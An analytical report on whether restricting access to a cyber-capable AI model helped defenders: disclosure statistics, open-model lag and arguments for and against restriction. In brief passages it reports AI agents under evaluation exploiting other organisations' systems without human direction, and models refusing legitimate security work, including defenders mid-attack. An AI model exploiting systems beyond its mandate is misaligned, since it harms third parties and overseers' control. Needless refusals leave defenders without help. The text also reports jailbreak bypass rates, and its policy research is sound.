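One well-run project can't show whether early access helps in general. Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, compared firms that had the model with firms that could not get it. The 13 firms with access were the launch partners, including Anthropic, plus IBM, which joined in May.

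The main comparison group was 267 Chinese companies, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. None of them could join the programme later. They had Chinese AI models, but one of the best, GLM-5.2, scored only 21.4 on ExploitBench.

Mosk used *difference in differences*, which measures how much more one group changed than another. As an invented example, suppose that firms with access and firms without it each published 100 flaws a month before April, and that afterwards those with access published 264 and the others 120. The first total is 2.2 times the second, so the estimated effect of access is an increase of 120%. The method assumes that, without the programme, both groups' totals would have grown at the same rate.

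For individual firms, the equation is

log(1 + *N*) = *α* + *δ* + *β* × *access*,

plus an error term. *N* is the number of flaws published in a firm's products that month, *α* is the firm's usual level, and *δ* is any change that month that affected all firms. *Access* is 1 once a firm has the model and 0 before that. Mosk estimated *β* at 0.784, using the six months before and after the launch. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means that access multiplied disclosures by *e*^0.784, or about 2.2. For an average firm that had published 29 flaws a month, this is about 36 more each month.

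The extra flaws included serious ones. The number of high-impact flaws, which could do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%. The number that an attacker could exploit remotely without a login or the victim's help roughly doubled. The number that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as the number that make a program crash.

Mosk found that the whole increase was in flaws published within three months of someone reserving a CVE identifier. The median time from reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22. This is decent evidence that the firms were finding new flaws rather than publishing old reports they had kept back, though a vendor may reserve an identifier only when a fix is nearly ready.

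There is little sign that China distorted the result by tightening its own disclosure rules in April. Published flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 a month to 193, and the share published through issuers outside the vendors' control barely changed. Mosk also repeated the calculation with an imaginary launch a year earlier and found no effect.

### How much of the increase came from the model?

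Access to Mythos Preview probably increased disclosures, but the size of the effect is less certain. It depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Estimated increase in disclosures |
|---|---|
| Chinese firms, to September 2026 | 119% |
| The same firms, with a separate effect from February, when Opus 4.6 came out | 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | 40% |

The second estimate accounts for Chinese firms also lacking Opus 4.6, which American firms could freely use. Part of the difference between the two groups had appeared by the time Mythos Preview officially launched. But the launch partners already had Mythos Preview in March, and the calculation attributes that month's increase to the earlier date, so it may underestimate Mythos Preview's effect.

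The third estimate compares the partners with more similar firms, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, but covers only two months after the launch. Mosk stopped there because some of these firms may have joined in the June expansion. Some may also have been among the 40 or more unnamed organisations that got access in April, in which case the comparison would understate the effect. All three estimates are positive, and an increase of between 40% and 120% seems a fair reading.

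Another reason for caution is that the firms' own teams account for only about a third of the total increase, according to records of who found the flaws. These teams found about 4 flaws per firm each month before they had access to the model and 32 afterwards, and this rise is the best evidence that the model helped.

Individuals with no stated employer also found three times as many vulnerabilities, up from about 11 to 33 per firm each month, although independent researchers did not have the model. Many outside finders were newcomers, who may have been using public AI models. Outside reports to Chinese firms also rose, but by much less, so the comparison with those firms doesn't remove this effect. Some of the 119% may therefore reflect growing outside interest in the products of large American companies.

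### Fixes and outside researchers

More discoveries could have overwhelmed the people who write patches. Mosk checked this using flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported to vendors. Firms with access to the model fixed these flaws no more slowly than other vendors, and the data make a slowdown of more than about 13% unlikely. Linux distributions, whose security teams did not have the model, also kept up, still taking a median of one day to ship a fix after a flaw became public.

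These figures cover only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed, so they leave out the backlog of unfixed findings.

Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found flaws in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code, relative to researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors, and were just as likely to remain active.

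This is roughly what Park and Park's model of competing hackers would predict when a company's own team becomes a much stronger competitor. The move also spreads some of the benefit to companies without access, which now get more attention from honest researchers.

The effect on each person was small, however. Even the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on these firms' code each found about one fewer flaw there every two years. Their reports to these firms may already have been falling before the launch. Newcomers more than made up for the lost reports, so the 57% doesn't mean that outsiders were abandoning the firms.

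### Exploited flaws

Restricted release is meant to reduce successful attacks, and published flaws are only an indirect measure of those. Mosk therefore checked two lists of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the 13 firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points (about two thirds) relative to Chinese firms.

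The share could have fallen this much without a large drop in attacks, because a share also falls when its denominator grows. The following table shows two ways the share could fall by the same amount.

| | Flaws published | Exploited within a month | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |
| After, if firms publish more and attackers use the same number | 2,800 | 14 | 0.5% |
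| After, if firms publish the same number and attackers use fewer | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |

Attackers exploit fewer flaws only in the last row, but the evidence fits the second row better. The number of exploited flaws at the firms with access did not change significantly compared with the 26 large non-Chinese firms. Both before and after the launch, the firms with access published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk concludes that the share of flaws exploited fell because the firms disclosed more flaws.

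The table simplifies the evidence, because the fall of 0.9 points and the steady count come from different comparisons. Attackers had exploited too few flaws in Chinese products for a reliable count. In the main period, they exploited only eight within three months of publication, compared with 59 at the firms with access. Reports of attacks on Chinese products also tend to come much later.

The fall in the share is uncertain. It was statistically significant relative to Chinese firms only for attacks within one month, and relative to the other large firms only for attacks within three months. The programme included only 13 firms, and Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

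Most of the decline was in zero-days, but that doesn't necessarily mean the firms were finding flaws before attackers could. Companies often learn of a zero-day because somebody notices an attack, while a flaw that an AI system finds by reading code usually has no attack connected with it. Adding many such flaws lowers the share of zero-days even if attackers use as many as before.

The steady count doesn't show that early access prevented nothing, either. Suppose attackers exploited 14 flaws both before and during the programme, but would have exploited 20 without it because they too were improving. The fixes would then have stopped attackers from exploiting six flaws, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the programme.

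The numbers are also too small to show a moderate benefit. The firms had about four zero-days a month, or about eight in the two months compared. If access had prevented a quarter of them, there would have been six, and chance could easily produce that difference. Before the launch, attackers had already prepared many of the zero-days they used in 2026, so any benefit may take longer to appear.

The counts are not strong evidence that attacks stayed level. Mosk says they rule out a doubling but not a moderate change. For attacks within three months, the 95% range runs from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%, but for attacks within one month it includes a doubling.

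The study is more informative about whether publishing so many flaws helped attackers. Attackers exploited 14 of the 2,800 flaws in the table. They would have exploited about 39 if they had been as interested in the extra flaws as in the earlier ones. There was no clear increase in attacks, even though the number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, and a widely used scoring system rated the new flaws about as likely to attract attacks as the old ones.

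Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws. If so, they may still use the other flaws later, on machines whose owners haven't installed the patches. AI could also increase attackers' capacity. The study follows flaws for at most three months after publication, so it would miss most of these later attacks.

Mosk's study has other limits. Anthropic chose large American companies with experienced security teams, and smaller firms might get less from the same model. The firms' own teams detect some of the attacks in the data, although the results were similar when the study used only the US government's list. The study counts disclosures and doesn't measure how many flaws remain.

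Mosk also has no data on whether users installed the patches. This is a serious gap because, in Landolt and colleagues' model, restricted release helps by getting patches to users before attackers have exploits. The study shows that vendors published more flaws and didn't take longer to release the fixes it could measure, but not how many hospitals, for example, were running the fixed versions when attackers first tried to get in.

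## How long restrictions last and whom they exclude

Restricting a model protects the hospitals only if they install the fixes before attackers have an equally good model. Attackers could steal the model or use somebody else's login, but their simplest option is to wait until another developer publishes a similar one.

### How far behind the open models are

For Mythos Preview, the wait was about four and a half months. Z.ai, a Chinese company also called Zhipu AI, announced GLM 5.3 on 14 August 2026, 129 days after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so capable of finding and exploiting flaws.

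Anthropic then compared the two models on flaws in browser engines. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. If each model made 410 attempts, that is about 49 successes against 57, a difference that chance could easily produce. But the test is too small to show that the models are equal, because its results are also consistent with GLM 5.3 being slightly better, or succeeding only about half as often as Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

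Most estimates of the usual lag are longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives separate figures for short tasks and long attacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index compiled by Epoch AI.

| Estimate | What counts as catching up | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | Matching a closed model's success rate on 70 tests of single skills | 4 months |
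| AISI, simulated networks | Getting as far through a long attack | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | Matching a closed model's score on the index | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues, benchmarks | Matching closed models' record scores on twelve tests since 2024 | About 8 months |
| Lbath and colleagues, real software | Somebody documenting that an open model found and confirmed flaws unaided | 10 to 14 months |

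Both AISI figures concern GLM 5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On single skills it matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, but on long attacks it matched only Opus 4.5, from the previous November. In the 32-step attack on a company network, it matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Open models therefore seem to catch up on individual skills before they can complete a whole break-in. In tests by the security firm Irregular, even GLM 5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), though this was Irregular's best result for an open model.

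The eight-month figure is an average over almost three years. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the average may overstate the current lag. The figures for real software are upper limits, because an open model counts only after somebody has tried it on real programs and published the results.

Scoring rules also affect how long the lag appears. Anthropic counted every attempt separately, while Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, counts everything the model achieved on ExploitBench in any of three runs. A model with a 30% chance of success in a single run has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three. The higher figure is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve, but comparing it with another model's single-run score would make the lag look too short.

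Attackers can also make up some of the lag by building better software to give an older model tools and divide up its work. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) describes such a system, with which GLM 5.3 produced 157 working exploits at $20.91 per case. GPT-5.5 produced 129 at $35.43 without that system, so the results don't show that GLM 5.3 is the better model.

### Leaks and substitutes

Some outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview before GLM 5.3 was available. Bloomberg reported in April that a few members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. They reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's contractors, partly by guessing the model's online location from where earlier models were located. Anthropic said it was investigating. The group reportedly had not used the model for hacking. It did not have the model's weights, so Anthropic could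 still cut off its access.

Restricting who can use a model also doesn't control what the model does in its developer's own tests. In July, without human direction, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating found and exploited previously unknown flaws in other organisations' systems. One target was Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Lbath and colleagues note similar events involving models from Anthropic and Meta.

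Others argue that attackers never needed Mythos Preview. AISLE, a security firm that sells its own AI system, tested eight other models, some of them small and cheap, on code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight detected a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. But AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, whereas Mythos Preview had to find it among the rest of the code.

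Such a test also needs plenty of sound code. Suppose a program has one flawed function among 10,000, and a small model always recognises the flaw but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions. It would report about 500 false alarms along with the real flaw. A fairer test would give a public model the whole program and the same budget, with no hints.

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that AISLE claimed to outperform it in several tests. This is plausible, since people found many flaws before AI. But the number of flaws that attackers could find only with Mythos matters more for deciding whether to restrict it, and nobody has a good count of those.

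### What a 120-day lead covers

Suppose selected defenders get a model on day 0 and find a serious flaw that same day. The vendor needs 100 days to release a patch, which is close to the usual time for reports sent through the Zero Day Initiative. Attackers get an equally good model on day 120, so users have 20 days to install the patch.

The table assumes that users who haven't installed the patch have the same chance of doing so each day. It uses the times that Lbath and colleagues cite for silent and manual updates. For slow organisations, it assumes half install the patch within 54 days, so 90% are safe after about six months. The last column shows a lead of 240 days, roughly the lag on benchmarks.

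| Users | Patch released | Half have it after | Protected on day 120 | Protected on day 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of a web service that the vendor runs | Day 100 | No wait | 100% | 100% |
| Users of a browser whose maker needs only 20 days | Day 20 | 27 days | 92% | Over 99% |
| Users of a program that updates itself silently | Day 100 | 27 days | 40% | 97% |
| Users who update by hand | Day 100 | 41 days | 29% | 91% |
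| Slow organisations | Day 100 | 54 days | 23% | 83% |
| Manual updaters of a library whose volunteer needs 200 days | Day 200 | 41 days | 0% | 49% |

When the 120-day lead ends, the protected users are mainly those who rely on web services or on a vendor that fixes flaws unusually fast. Most hospitals that run their own mail servers would still be vulnerable. If the defenders took 30 days to find the flaw, the patch would arrive on day 130, ten days after the lead ended.

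A short lead can still help users it doesn't fully protect. If attackers had the model from day 0 and found the flaw at once, the average user who updates by hand would be exposed for about 159 days. The 120-day lead reduces that to about 42 days. The real benefit is probably smaller, because attackers can start studying the patch on day 100, even without a model as good as the defenders'. Lbath and colleagues advise vendors with early access to search their most exposed code first, which makes sense given the short lead.

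### Saxe's case against restriction

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, made the fullest case for wider access in the summer of 2026, after the US government had cut off access to Anthropic's restricted models. He argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that the outcome depends on who adopts AI fastest, and that defenders could win if developers gave them access to the best tools.

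Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks attackers will mostly avoid closed models because the developers keep logs, which would expose an attacker's methods and targets if the developer later noticed the misuse. Some attackers have taken the risk, including in cases Saxe cites. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's Claude Code agent against about thirty organisations and broken into a few. Monitoring exposed the campaign, but only after some of the break-ins. Logs may deter even less when an attacker needs a model only once, because the attacker keeps the exploit after the developer closes the account.

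Saxe's next premise is that attackers can use open models only a few months behind. They can run GLM 5.2 privately on eight high-end processors and retrain it to accept any request. The evidence supports him on safeguards. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, says that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong they are. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM 5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards.

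But when Saxe wrote, open models were not yet close to Mythos Preview. GLM 5.2 scored less than half as high on ExploitBench, as Mosk notes, so the restriction still kept some capability from attackers. GLM 5.3 made Saxe's premise much stronger within two months. AISI accepts that the lag is short but calls it "preparation time" for defenders who have the best closed models. A short lag is therefore a reason to end a restriction early, but it doesn't show that the restriction was useless.

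Saxe also points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have more processors, and control the software, so they can check it before release. Public records give him some support. In 2026 the number of CVE records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, compared with 1.6 times for records from third parties. Lbath and colleagues infer that the owners of code have gained the most from AI so far. But attackers can choose the program with the fewest defenders, and a bank's large security team doesn't help a volunteer who maintains a library alone unless it sends her fixes.

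Saxe expects defenders to gain more from AI because a skilled team of attackers can already break into any organisation. That may be true of the best teams, but they could use AI to attack more organisations at once. Less skilled attackers have more to gain, as Shevlane and Dafoe argued about publishing research. Saxe replies that AI tools for deceiving people have been widely available for years and attackers haven't used them to revolutionise their operations. This is useful evidence about phishing, but a tool that writes exploits removes a different obstacle.

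Finally, Saxe thinks nobody can stop these abilities from spreading, because that would take more cooperation between the United States and China than they have managed on Taiwan, Iran or climate change. He is probably right, but delaying the spread doesn't require a treaty. Z.ai voluntarily held back its weights for two weeks, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model during that time. However, that delay is much shorter than the 100 days a patch takes.

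Saxe wants developers to offer closed models widely, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse, and American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. Otherwise, he fears, most AI in democracies could run on models that China indirectly controls, including models that execute commands on servers. His argument about monitoring supports wide access to closed models but counts against publishing weights, since nobody can monitor a downloaded model. He concedes that open models would help attackers "in the shadows" but judges dependence on China to be more dangerous, without estimating either risk.

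### Defenders without access

Independent researchers had only public models while Glasswing's members were using Mythos Preview, and public models often refuse security work. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026) summarises a July TechCrunch report in which security professionals complained about these refusals. An employee of a smartphone component maker said that the model stopped working as soon as it detected a security task. Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group said that testers need exploits because it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to use it. The faulty code may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration.

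Some users approved through the verification programmes said that the same request could still get a full answer one day, a reduced one the next and a refusal the day after. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, thought that the restrictions were pushing law-abiding researchers towards Chinese open models such as GLM.

Some researchers didn't object to the filters, which rarely got in their way because they used AI only to explain unfamiliar code or write supporting tools. Crowdfense, a company that deals in exploits, used closed models for reverse engineering but preferred to run its own for finding flaws. An unreported flaw can be worth millions of dollars, and the company didn't want the details to leave its systems, so looser filters would not win back customers like it.

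Refusals can matter most during an attack, when defenders have no time to apply for approval. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, argues that American models' guardrails led them to refuse to help Hugging Face's defenders during an attack in July, and that a Chinese open model helped instead. This is one incident, and Wei uses it to argue for open AI, but it shows a harm to defenders that counting blocked attackers would miss.

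Defenders outside the United States can also lose access to a model overnight. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) describes how Zhipu made GLM 5.2 fully open in June, in response to an American order that cut off access to an Anthropic model. This matters to a foreign hospital or software company because nobody can switch off a model that it has already downloaded.

Small maintainers, the group that worried O'Shei, have a different problem, a shortage of time. Giving them the model would help them check reports and draft patches, but it wouldn't add to the hours they can work.

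### Who profits from scarcity

Developers that restrict a powerful model can charge selected customers for it, and warnings about its danger also advertise its power. Critics suspect that these developers exaggerate the risks of open models because those models are cheaper competitors. In AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM 5.2 cost $6.12 on the tasks that both models always solved.

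*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, accuses closed developers of dramatically increasing their lobbying against open models as those models catch up. Lawfare cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration who said that every three to five months, leading developers or their allies asked the administration to ban open-weight models. This claim rests on one anonymous source, who doesn't identify the companies.

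Commercial motives are real, but they don't only favour restriction. Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos Preview from most customers. Its test of GLM 5.3 also showed that a free model performed about as well as its restricted one. That result makes the restricted model look less scarce, though it could help Anthropic argue for rules on open models. Z.ai and AISLE have commercial interests too, so evaluators that don't sell models, such as AISI and CAISI, are safer sources for measurements of the lag.

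### Has restriction prevented misuse?

Nobody has measured how many attacks access controls have prevented. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for fifteen proposed defences and found it weak for access controls on AI models. For a moderate grade, someone other than the seller had to have measured the defence's effect on real software. Developers have introduced identity checks, but no study has measured their effect on misuse. A defence with a weak grade may still work. Isolating computers that no longer receive patches is sensible advice, and it got the same grade.

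A criminal whom OpenAI turns away can download GLM 5.3, so counting closed accounts or refused requests would not show whether restrictions stop people from hacking. Fasano and colleagues found that Claude's safeguards resisted some simple attacks, but their tests do not show whether anyone gave up hacking as a result.

The release of GLM 5.3 is a rough test of what restricting access had prevented. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued around early October that releasing Mythos with open weights in April would have been "more or less fine". More than a month after Z.ai published GLM 5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected open models to increase the number of security incidents but not to cause a sudden jump in risk.

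PHP2Shell and several other serious flaws then became public in what people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it and should have been clearer about what "fine" meant. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM 5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from Firefox users, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit it.

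October's events don't show that restriction had been preventing attacks, because honest researchers reported the PHP2Shell flaws and it is unclear how much attackers used AI. The quiet weeks before October don't show that restriction was unnecessary, because Glasswing's members had already spent more than four months finding and fixing flaws when GLM 5.3 came out. Attackers would have had a chance to find those flaws first if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview in April. If restriction worked, the later release of an open model would do less harm, and people might conclude that the danger had never been serious.

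The records on attacks are not yet enough to choose between these explanations. Lbath and colleagues' figures from the US agency's catalogue cover flaws published up to mid-July, before Z.ai released GLM 5.3. The researchers confirm that attackers have used AI agents, but they found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to those agents. Saxe similarly interprets reports from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as showing that, up to July, AI had mostly improved familiar methods, such as gathering information about targets and deceiving people.
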